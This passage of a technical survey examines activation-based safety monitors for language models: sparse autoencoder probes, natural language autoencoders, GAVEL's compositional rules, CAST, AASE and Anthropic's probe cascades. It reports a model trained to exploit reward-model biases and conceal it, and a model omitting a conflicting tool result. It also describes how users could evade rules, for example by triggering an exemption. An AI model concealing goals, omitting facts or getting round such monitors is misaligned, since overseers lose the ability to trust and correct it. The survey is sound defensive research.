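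They then tested whether the new probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with the new probes among the options and once without, and compared the test results. The new probes did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. The probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or mislabelled examples, and they often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

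The meaning of a feature for the phrase "living room" did not carry over to French. The feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. Claude has features for "small" that are shared across several languages, but this does not guarantee that a given feature will work outside English.

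Smith and colleagues found the same weakness on harmful intent. No single feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. It scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some relevant information. They scaled back their basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool, partly because a question-mark feature had revealed a flaw in their dataset.

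OpenAI's results were more favourable. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used the GPT-4o dictionary to detect harassment, violence, wrong factual answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes that used each feature's highest value in the passage beat ordinary last-token probes on most tasks. The feature-based probes again generalised poorly when trained on English and tested on other languages.

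Some of this advantage may come from looking at the whole passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the highest value across tokens in the same way, their feature-based probes won 19.6% of comparisons with ordinary last-token probes, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a stronger baseline that learns how to weight the tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

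A person could read and question a rule with ten named features, but a weighted sum of 1,000 is about as hard to inspect as an ordinary probe. Tillman and Mossing got the best results with about 1,000 features, although ten were competitive for harassment when training data was plentiful.

### A detector that went into production

The clearest practical success is in detecting personal information. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter that does this for messages to Rakuten's AI agents. A small separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and a classifier uses the model's sparse autoencoder features to label tokens as a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. The developers trained the classifier on synthetic messages for privacy reasons, and it generalized to real messages considerably better than probes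 on raw activations did.

Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96% for the feature-based classifier, against 51% when the same small model answered in words. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Language-model judges of comparable accuracy cost between 10 and 500 times as much to run. A smaller conventional classifier, fine-tuned for the task, matched the feature-based one at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted.

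This filter detects what is in the second column of the table of exchanges. It should flag the customer's address and ignore the scammer's request, which suits a company that wants to strip out private data but doesn't help one that wants to stop scams. The filter also reads the internals of a model that never answers the user, so it is effectively a text monitor. Rakuten can replace the model behind its agents without changing the filter, which settles the fourth test.

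Sparse autoencoder features could also help detect threats that nobody has labelled. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe examples and flag whatever looks unusual. In models with at least eight billion parameters, switching one such method from ordinary activations to sparse autoencoder features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. However, flagging an input as unusual does not identify which part of a policy the user has broken.

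### Why features go missing

The sparsity penalty can make a feature absent when its concept is present. Suppose a request for an address produces the activation r + a, where r and a are perpendicular unit vectors for "request" and "address". An autoencoder could represent this activation with two features, each with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also learn a single feature for "request for an address", pointing along (r + a)/√2, with a value of √2. The reconstruction is equally good, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

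Training therefore favours the specialised feature, and the general "request" feature stays at zero. A rule that names "request" would catch requests for phone numbers but miss those for addresses. Researchers call this absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more training data does not reliably fix it. Some newer designs reduce it. In a related problem called feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, so a rule would have to name them all.

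Autoencoders are especially likely to miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. If real models behave similarly, autoencoders may miss concepts that security rules need, such as "deceptive request for an address", which is presumably rare in ordinary text.

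The same researchers also trained autoencoders on real activations while holding parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that training has found one of the model's own concepts. The labeled feature may still be a useful detector, but the owner has to measure its errors.

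Retraining the autoencoder can also change a feature's identity. Ghosh and colleagues compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found substantially different features even when only the random starting point changed. In reply, Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features carry little useful signal and fall into groups that together span much the same directions in each run.

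That reply is reassuring about the information in the activations, but a rule has to name particular features. Feature 122774, for "living room", exists only in one dictionary for one layer of one model. Organisations that want to share rules over such features would also have to share the dictionary. After a model update, they could keep the old dictionary and risk the same drift as with any other probe, or train a new one and work out what its features mean.

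### Descriptions in ordinary language

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the fixed dictionary with free text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation as ĥ from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

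The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always predicting h̄ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, which brings their score to about 0.3 to 0.4. The joint training then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

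A rule could use these descriptions by having another model judge whether they mention a forbidden concept. Anthropic tests for evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, in this way. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and a grader flagged the response if any description showed awareness. On a hand-checked sample of 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with the researchers 97% of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method found awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations on its chat service.

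The method flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts from inside Anthropic. Both were false positives, conversations about designing evaluations in which nobody was testing the model. In a test involving blackmail, the method detected awareness less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The descriptions did not mention the model's suspicion even right next to the words in which the model wrote it down.

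The descriptions are easy to read, but they often include false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Broad themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than specifics. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a sentence that helps the reconstructor pick out the right activation can wrongly explain what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify single claims.

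Later work has reduced the number of false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a reward for claims that could be checked against the text. Using this reward only in a short final phase of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the reconstruction target and curbed the growth of invented claims in three families of models. Both approaches deal most directly with claims about the text, and claims about what the model is thinking remain much harder to check.

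The method's best results come from investigations. In one test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One of its odd habits was putting chocolate into recipes. An AI auditor then had to find the common cause of these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the method's natural language descriptions and under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying idea of reward-model bias.

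The method takes too much compute to monitor every token. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and reading a whole transcript this way becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. A company could still use the method on the few exchanges that a lightweight probe has flagged. On model updates, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model but did not study it carefully.

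### Whether the model uses what it represents

A feature can be active without affecting the output. For example, a feature for deception might activate when a model reads a deceptive message but not change what the model writes. Researchers can test whether a feature affects the output by editing the activations as the model runs, which is a form of steering, and seeing whether the output changes.

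Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet. At the end of the first line, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that token. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". This is fair evidence that the description captured, though imperfectly, a plan the model was using.

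A rule against scam messages can use any feature that reliably accompanies scams, whether or not the feature helps to produce them. But the correlation may hold only in the data where it was found. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated AI-written from human-written essays with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop.

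Rules about motives require causal evidence. If a policy forbids flattering users at the expense of the truth, someone has to establish that the model would have answered differently had the user held another opinion. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test of how well such counterfactuals can be predicted. An AI predictor reads a transcript and estimates whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor can also consult natural language descriptions, labelled sparse autoencoder features or a model trained to answer questions about activations. According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), these tools added nothing to what the chain of thought already showed.

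Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they tried to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their attempts to improve the method helped, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

In one of Anthropic's checks on Opus 4.6, the user asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its internal states referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A rule that stops the model whenever "deception" appears in the descriptions would have stopped it here. The only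 fair ground for doing so was that the model left out the tool's result, and a text monitor could have found that omission by comparing the tool's output with the answer.

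## Rules built by combining features

A single feature can rarely describe a forbidden act. Asking someone for an address is usually harmless, and so is deceiving a character in a story, but a scam message deceives a real person while asking for their address. A rule can instead combine several simpler features, much as an intrusion detection rule combines several traces of an attack. GAVEL (Rozenfeld et al., ICLR 2026) is the most developed version of this idea.

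### Twenty-three elements and nine rules

Rozenfeld and colleagues criticize existing probes, which developers usually train on broad collections of misuse such as "hate speech" or "cybercrime". These probes learn whatever the examples have in common, so a hate-speech probe may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. Each new policy also needs a new dataset, and when a probe fires, it is hard to tell which part of the conversation triggered it.

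The paper's alternative is the cognitive element, a small, labelled unit of model behaviour that a detector recognises from activations. The paper uses 23. Seven are instructions to a person, such as "click" or "download"; three are tasks, such as creating content; six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human; and seven are topics, such as taxation. A single token can carry several elements or none.

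A rule joins elements with AND, OR and NOT. The table below lists all nine rules in the paper, with the recall Rozenfeld and colleagues measured on Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each rule, the last column gives an invented harmless conversation that would also satisfy the rule as worded.

| Violation | Condition | Recall | Harmless match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 95% | Shop newsletter with a link |
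| SQL injection, an attack on databases | Write a database query AND incorrect query syntax | 89% | Correcting a student's broken query |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial AND (emotional OR posing as human OR sycophantic) | 90% | Dialogue for a paranoid character in a novel |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 100% | Staff training that quotes abuse |
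| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics | 99% | School essay on voting systems |
| Racist content | Create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 99% | History handout that quotes propaganda |
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation | 86% | Stern but genuine reminder of a late-filing penalty |
| Romance scam | Emotional AND (any instruction OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR posing as human) | 100% | Companion character that recommends a book to buy |
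| Online shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction | 90% | Genuine refund chat |

Some rules fit their policies much more closely than others. The rule on racist content requires hostile language as well as a topic, so most conversations about ethnicity should not match. The phishing rule has no element for deception, so it covers any email that asks the reader to click something. The elections rule is meant to catch propaganda but covers everything written about electoral politics. Taken literally, the phishing and elections rules would also block acceptable work.

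### Training the detector

To teach the detector an element, Rozenfeld and colleagues first build an "excitation dataset" of about 300 short texts, written by GPT-4.1, that express the element. One example for "making a threat" is "You will regret this unless you pay me." The monitored model then receives each text inside an instruction to revise it while thinking about making threats, and the system records activations as the model writes its revision.

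Feeding in the texts without the instruction gave a less accurate detector, and so did asking for a revision without naming the element. But the instruction also makes the training situation slightly artificial, because no user will tell the model to think about threats. The detector could partly learn to recognize when the model is representing threats, including when it explains to a worried customer why a message is a scam.

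In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and another step then processes each token separately. The system records the attention outputs, which gave an average recall of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for activations from the later step. More than half of that gap came from racist content, where recall rose from 31% to 100%. On Mistral-7B, layers 13 to 26 worked best, and the system joins their attention outputs into one long list per token.

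The detector is a small recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries some memory from each to the next. It works on segments of five tokens and returns a separate probability for each element. On a workstation graphics card, it added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds needed to generate each token, an overhead of less than 1%.

Every training text has exactly one label. This lets different groups contribute datasets without coordinating, but the labels can be wrong. For example, the sentence about regret also contains a demand for payment, and "send or transfer" is another of the 23 elements, so training on that label pushes the detector to treat the demand as absent. The detector still often found overlapping elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues report that 54% of the dialogues they analysed had at least one token with several elements above their thresholds.

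The training data also contains no ordinary text. Rozenfeld and colleagues count this as an advantage because nobody has to collect harmless examples. But what a probe detects depends heavily on its negative examples, and here the detector learns "click" by contrast with threats, flattery and database queries. A lentil soup recipe should score low on all 23 elements, yet the training data contains nothing like it. Calibrating the thresholds afterwards can partly compensate for this.

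### A phishing rule in operation

Elements come and go during a conversation, so the system keeps a record called the presence vector. For each element c at token t, it stores

s_t[c] = 1 if the detector found c in any of the last N tokens, and 0 otherwise

In the experiments, N covers the whole conversation, so an element stays present once it has appeared. A rule made only of ANDs and ORs can therefore switch from false to true but never back. This makes "this rule has not fired" a safety property, which a monitor can enforce exactly even if it can only halt the model.

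When a rule fires, the system can stop the model, replace its answer with prepared text, or steer its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection.

The paper gives the phishing rule in a readable syntax. Under this rule, the system should refuse when the model is creating content and at least one of three directives is present: `directive:click`, `directive:grant` or `directive:personal_information`.

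It also gives a formula that is supposed to mean the same thing, in which ∧ stands for AND and ∨ for OR:

c₈ ∧ (c₂ ∨ c₆ ∨ c₂₀)

Suppose a user asks the model to write an email from a bank's security team, and the detector makes no mistakes. The table shows what both versions of the rule do as the model writes.

| Sentence just written | Elements that become present | Readable rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
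| "We noticed unusual activity on your account." | Create content (c₈) | False | False |
| "Please approve the sign-in request on your phone." | Grant or approve (c₅) | True | False |
| "Then reply with your date of birth." | Provide or give (c₆), personal information (c₂₀) | True | True |

The two versions give different results at the second sentence. An attacker who has already stolen a password may need only that approval to get into the account. The readable rule would stop the model there, while the formula would let it continue to the third sentence. If the email ended after the second sentence, the formula would fail to flag the email.

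### Checking the wording against the formula

The disagreement comes from a slip in the paper. Its list of elements gives "grant or approve" the number 5, but the formula uses 6, which is "provide or give". The formula has a 6 in both the text and the table of rules, so the experiments probably used that version.

The readable rule describes "personal information" as a directive, but the list puts it among the topics and defines it as the presence of sensitive personal data, which can appear without anyone asking for it. The list also gives "go somewhere" the same definition as "download or install".

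The mismatches between the readable rules and their formulas are easy to correct, and a careful reading is enough to find them. This is an advantage of written rules, because nobody could find the equivalent mistake by reading the thousands of weights in an ordinary probe. Still, the mismatches remained in a peer-reviewed paper that argues such rules make safeguards auditable. A reviewer who approved the readable version would have approved a rule that differs from the formula.

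A program that looked up every name could catch some of these errors. It would reject `directive:personal_information`, because no directive has that name, but it would not detect a 6 typed for a 5, since both are valid elements. Organisations that share rules should therefore generate the formula from the readable version instead of writing it by hand.

Even when a rule's formula is correct, the meaning of each element depends on the texts used to train its detector. Two organisations could use the same rule with different training texts for "click" and get different verdicts. Sharing a rule responsibly therefore means sharing the texts too, which Rozenfeld and colleagues propose to do. Someone then has to read the texts and test the resulting detector.

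### How errors combine

Suppose three elements each appear falsely in 5% of harmless conversations, and these errors are independent. A rule that joins them with OR is wrong whenever at least one of them is, which happens in

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

of harmless conversations. If the rule also requires a fourth element with the same error rate, as the phishing rule does, the rate falls to

0.143 × 0.05 ≈ 0.7%

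The lower false positive rate assumes that the fourth element is also detected by mistake, so the case for combining elements is weaker than it seems. When a shop owner asks for a newsletter, the model is in fact creating content, so the fourth element is present and the false positive rate returns to 14.3%. A phishing rule is most likely to obstruct people who write emails for work.

The romance rule is a more extreme case. It requires an emotional tone, at least one of eight instructions or payment topics, and an attempt to build trust or pose as human. If each element were falsely detected in 5% of conversations, the rule would fire on about 0.16% of conversations through false detections alone. In a companion app, the emotional tone and human persona are part of the service, so the rule would fire whenever any of the eight alternatives was detected. At least one would be falsely detected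 in 34% of conversations.

Assuming independence may also understate the false positive rate. A single network produces all 23 scores from the same activations, so a strange passage may cause false detections of several elements at once. In the worst case for the four-element rule, every false detection of "create content" would coincide with a false detection of one of the others, and the rate would be 5% instead of 0.7%.

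Conversation length has an even larger effect, because an element stays in the presence vector once it has been detected. If errors arrived at a constant rate, each false element would have a 40% chance of appearing in a conversation ten times as long, and the four-element rule would fire falsely on about 31% of these conversations. A shorter window would reduce false alarms, but it could miss a slow scam in which the model builds trust several days before asking for money.

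AND also lowers recall. If the detector finds each element in 90% of the violations that contain it, a rule that needs two elements catches 81% and one that needs three catches 73%, again assuming independence. OR raises recall when a violation contains several of the alternatives, because detecting any one of them is enough.

False positives also accumulate across a shared library of rules. With 1,000 independent rules that each flag 0.01% of harmless conversations, almost 10% of harmless conversations would trigger at least one rule. An organisation that loads every available rule can therefore make its system unusable, even if each rule is very accurate on its own.

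Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score for rules that use only AND, so that operators can adjust sensitivity. It is the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities, which for k elements is

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

A rule's score should be high only when every element is present. A probability close to zero lowers the score enough to ensure this, but an intermediate one does so less reliably. If two elements have probabilities of 0.95 and a third has 0.20, the score is 0.57, so a rule with a threshold of 0.5 would fire even though the third element is probably absent.

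### The trouble with NOT

GAVEL's rules may include NOT, though none of the nine does. A company might want one to exempt security training:

`create content AND click AND NOT explaining scams`

Missing a detection normally lets a violation through, but when the element is under NOT, it blocks a legitimate user. If the detector recognises "explaining scams" in 90% of training notices, the exemption fails for the other 10%. False detections, normally just annoying, become dangerous under NOT, because a phishing email goes out if the detector wrongly finds an explanation of scams in it.

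Users can also trigger the exemption themselves. Someone who wants a phishing email could first ask for a paragraph on how to recognise fraud. If the window covers the whole conversation, that paragraph switches the rule off for the rest of the conversation.

A rule can also block honest users because of the order in which the model writes. A training notice might show the sample message first and explain the trick underneath. When the model writes "click the link below", it has not yet written the explanation, so a monitor that halts generation would stop it there. Holding the answer back and checking it once it is complete would solve this.

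Exemptions also make thresholds harder to set. Raising the threshold for every element reduces false alarms by making "click" harder to trigger, but it also increases them by making the exemption harder to obtain. A company that needs exemptions would usually do better to attach them to the user's identity.

### What the evaluation measured

Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote descriptions of nine kinds of misuse and had GPT-4.1 generate 150 conversations for each, 50 of which they reserved for setting thresholds. They added 500 harmless conversations per category on closely related subjects. For racism, these included questions about the history and culture of particular ethnic groups. The conversations were 7 to 18 exchanges long, and GPT-5 checked them.

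The monitors were also run on 1,000 broader conversations from two existing collections, UltraChat and DialogueSum. The most informative comparison is with a classifier that reads activations but learns the nine misuse categories directly, without elements. Llama Guard 4, a text classifier from Meta, is a reference point for monitors that do not read activations.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | Near-miss conversations flagged | UltraChat flagged | DialogueSum flagged |
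|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 94% | Under 1% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Classifier for whole categories | 0.97 | 91% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 79% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

On near-miss conversations, GAVEL clearly did better than the whole-category classifier at the chosen thresholds. The difference was greatest for phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged almost none. Nearly all of GAVEL's advantage in AUROC came from phishing and elections. In the other seven categories, the two methods' scores were within 0.02 of each other, and the classifier was slightly ahead in three. Better thresholds might therefore have closed much of the gap.

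On UltraChat the order reversed, and GAVEL flagged almost three times as many conversations as the classifier. This is a problem for a method promoted mainly for its precision. UltraChat consists of instructional conversations, many of which ask for a piece of writing, and four of the nine rules require only such a request plus something else. The lack of ordinary text in training may also have contributed. Some flagged conversations, such as a request for an essay about an election, may fully match a rule. In those cases the detector worked correctly and the rule is too broad.

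GAVEL's false positive rates on near misses are less certain than the table suggests, because they vary between experiments. For online shopping scams, the rate is 0% in the main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the test of attention outputs. For racist content, the rates are 0%, 2% and 9%, respectively. Different thresholds or layers could explain this, but a gap as large as 0% to 14% would matter to an operator.

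GPT-4 provides a stronger text baseline than Llama Guard. When it received the definitions behind GAVEL's rules and judged undisguised conversations, its average recall was 94%, the same as GAVEL's. For elections, however, it flagged 30% of the harmless conversations. Without the definitions, it flagged none of them, but its recall for elections fell from 85% to 66%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 applied the elections rule as worded, while GAVEL's detector had learned something narrower. If so, GAVEL's low false positive rate for elections is partly luck, and the text of the rule is a poor guide to what the system will do.

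In one subtle case, a model promoted a particular service while giving apparently neutral medical advice. GAVEL's rule for this required a healthcare topic, deception or promotion, and trust-building or role-play. It caught 73% of 250 such conversations with a 1% false positive rate, while GPT-4 caught 24% with a 0% false positive rate. This is good evidence that a combination of elements can capture a covert act. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and a current text monitor might recognise the promotion far more often.

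Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested detectors trained only on English texts on four randomly chosen categories in Spanish and Mandarin. Recall ranged from 86% to 98%, and false positive rates were at most 2%. Tax scams were easier to detect in both languages than in English. By contrast, the sparse autoencoder feature for "living room" that Kantamneni and colleagues studied failed in French. The comparison is loose because it sets trained detectors for broad behaviours against a single unsupervised feature, but it suggests that labelled elements can have a fairly stable meaning across languages.

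The same texts and rules also worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, although smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations. The owner of each model has to record new activations and train a new detector, but can reuse everything people wrote. This partly solves the problem of model updates, because the rules don't need to be rewritten, although their error rates have to be measured again. None of these models has more than about eight billion parameters, so it remains unclear how well the approach works on the largest models.

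### How far to trust the numbers

For most of these results, the same team chose the violations, defined the elements, wrote the rules and specified the harmless conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so a phishing conversation in the test may resemble the training sentences for "click" in ways that a criminal's request would not. The thresholds come partly from held-out conversations of the same kind. This is a reasonable way to show that the method can work, which is all Rozenfeld and colleagues set out to do, but it provides little evidence about error rates in deployment.

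UltraChat and DialogueSum are outside that loop, and the false positive rate rose to 8.8% on UltraChat. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe both collections as natural conversations, but ChatGPT generated the conversations in UltraChat. Results on real traffic could be better or worse.

GAVEL comes with an automated tool that produces elements, training texts and rules from a description of a violation. Rozenfeld and colleagues applied it to samples from three existing safety benchmarks. Recall was 76% for phishing guidance, 97% for political risk, and 91% and 98% for two kinds of hate speech. They report no false positive rates for these tests, so a detector that fired too often could have achieved the same recall.

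No independent group seems to have published a test of GAVEL so far, though *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper about activation monitors for AI agents, lists GAVEL among its references. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* describes a presentation of GAVEL at Black Hat USA 2026, a large security conference. The stated goal was an open collection of elements and rules similar to those for Snort and YARA. Such a collection would be the best route to better evidence, since outsiders would test the rules on their own traffic. It would also lead people to look for ways of causing harm without activating the elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it to future work.

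### CAST and AASE

Lee and colleagues attached logical conditions to activations before GAVEL did, when they introduced conditional activation steering (CAST) in 2024. CAST compares the activations for a user's prompt with a direction for some condition, such as "this is about hate speech". If the match is close enough, it adds another direction that makes the model refuse. Users can combine conditions, for example to refuse anything about hate speech or adult content. They can also make the model refuse anything *not* about legal advice, which confines it to that subject, but the model then wrongly refuses any legal question the detector misses.

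CAST's conditions are whole topics or categories of misuse, so its logic can select among categories but cannot define a specific act from smaller parts. Rozenfeld and colleagues criticise this limitation and report poor results for CAST, with an average AUROC of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 60% on near-miss conversations. Their test used only CAST's detection step and fed it each long conversation as one continuous string. On tax scams the AUROC was 0.08, so harmless conversations nearly always scored higher than scams. A score so far below chance suggests that the condition direction matched the data poorly, and CAST might do better on the single prompts it was designed for.

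A probe may learn a topic instead of an act. Google's *AASE* (2026) addresses this problem differently, by training probes on pairs of examples designed to isolate the safety-relevant difference from topic and style. This is the same remedy as using real delivery forms, rather than recipes, as the harmless examples for a scam probe. *AASE* has separate techniques for harmful content, prompt injection and company policies.

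Google tested the probes on seven models from three families. The probes detected between 88% and 100% of 87 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on six of the seven models. They detected all 262 attacks from InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection, on every model, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 1.00. Storing the models' numbers at much lower precision barely reduced the separation between harmful and harmless cases. The probe takes 0.002 milliseconds to run once the model has computed its activations.

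If both InjecAgent figures come from the same data, catching every attack on the weakest model would mean flagging at least 12% of the harmless cases, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. If a threshold catches every attack at a false positive rate of f, the curve reaches 100% recall at f, so all the area missing from a perfect score lies to the left of that point and cannot be larger than f. The weakest model's AUROC is 0.88, which leaves 0.12 missing, so f is at least 12%.

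Google also reports that *AASE* detected 88% of harmful content, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's classifier. Google's summary of *AASE* (2026) notes that the threshold used in this comparison accepts more false positives in exchange for higher sensitivity, but it does not give the false positive rate, so the comparison cannot establish which monitor is better.

For company policies, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on three examples. Each policy has its own probe, which avoids the errors that build up when a rule depends on several uncertain elements. But a company with a new policy needs new pairs of examples and a new probe, whereas a GAVEL user may only have to write another line.

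## Probes trained from a written policy

Most developers train a separate probe for each policy despite the extra work. They start from a written policy, collect or generate examples, label each one as harmful or harmless, and train a probe on the labeled examples. The probe then returns one score for the whole policy. Developers don't have to choose elements or join them with AND and OR, and the probe can learn distinctions that would be hard to write as a formula.

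The disadvantage of these probes is that the rule is stored in their weights, where nobody can edit it as text. Suppose a company that forbids exploit writing decides to allow it for hacking competitions. It has to change the policy document, relabel the affected examples, retrain the probe, reset the threshold and test the result, whereas it could update a prompted text monitor by adding a sentence to the prompt.

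### Anthropic's linear probe

Anthropic's policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a "constitution", a document that describes what Claude may and may not help with. Language models use it to generate synthetic exchanges for training classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 to classify exchanges from their text, then trained a probe to match that classifier's scores. Training the probe directly on the labels of the synthetic exchanges worked about as well.

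The probe is linear, like the worked example with three numbers, but it reads the activations at every layer, joined into one long list. Its raw score for a token is a logit, z, which converts to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 3 means about 95%. The probe must give a score after every token so that the system can stop an answer partway, but each training label covers a whole exchange.

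A single token with a freakishly high score could therefore stop a harmless answer. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of the latest 16 tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is −1.25, and the probe still treats the exchange as harmless. But averaging delays detection slightly. If the scores change from −2 to 3 when harmful text begins, the average takes seven tokens to rise above zero. In deployment, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value, so it stores only one number.

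Labels for whole exchanges also cause trouble at the start of an exchange. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which only one turns to nerve agents. The opening then appears in training once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless", and ordinary training would push its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight that grows with its score:

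w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all positions)

The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the usual classification losses. The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose an exchange has only three positions, with averaged logits of −3, −3 and 2. The last position receives about 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 if all three positions counted equally, so the probe is barely penalized for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.10 instead of 0.74, so a single confident false alarm is penalized heavily. This weighting suits a live monitor, because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

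Both changes helped, and using them together worked best. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information out of a model. The attack success rate, which counts harmful answers that no flag interrupted, was about 1.4%. The rate rose when the probe read fewer layers. The probe did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

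This is a clear improvement on Anthropic's 2025 finding that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. Running the probes still takes negligible computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

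### Where the 40-fold saving comes from

Anthropic does not rely on the probe alone. It uses a cascade, in which the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. The system cost about one fortieth as much to run as Anthropic's earlier design, in which a text classifier checked every exchange.

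Part of that saving has nothing to do with activations. Between the two designs, Anthropic built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and screened everything, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If running the second classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, the two cascades cost

two text classifiers: 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

probe and text classifier: 0 + 0.055 = 0.055

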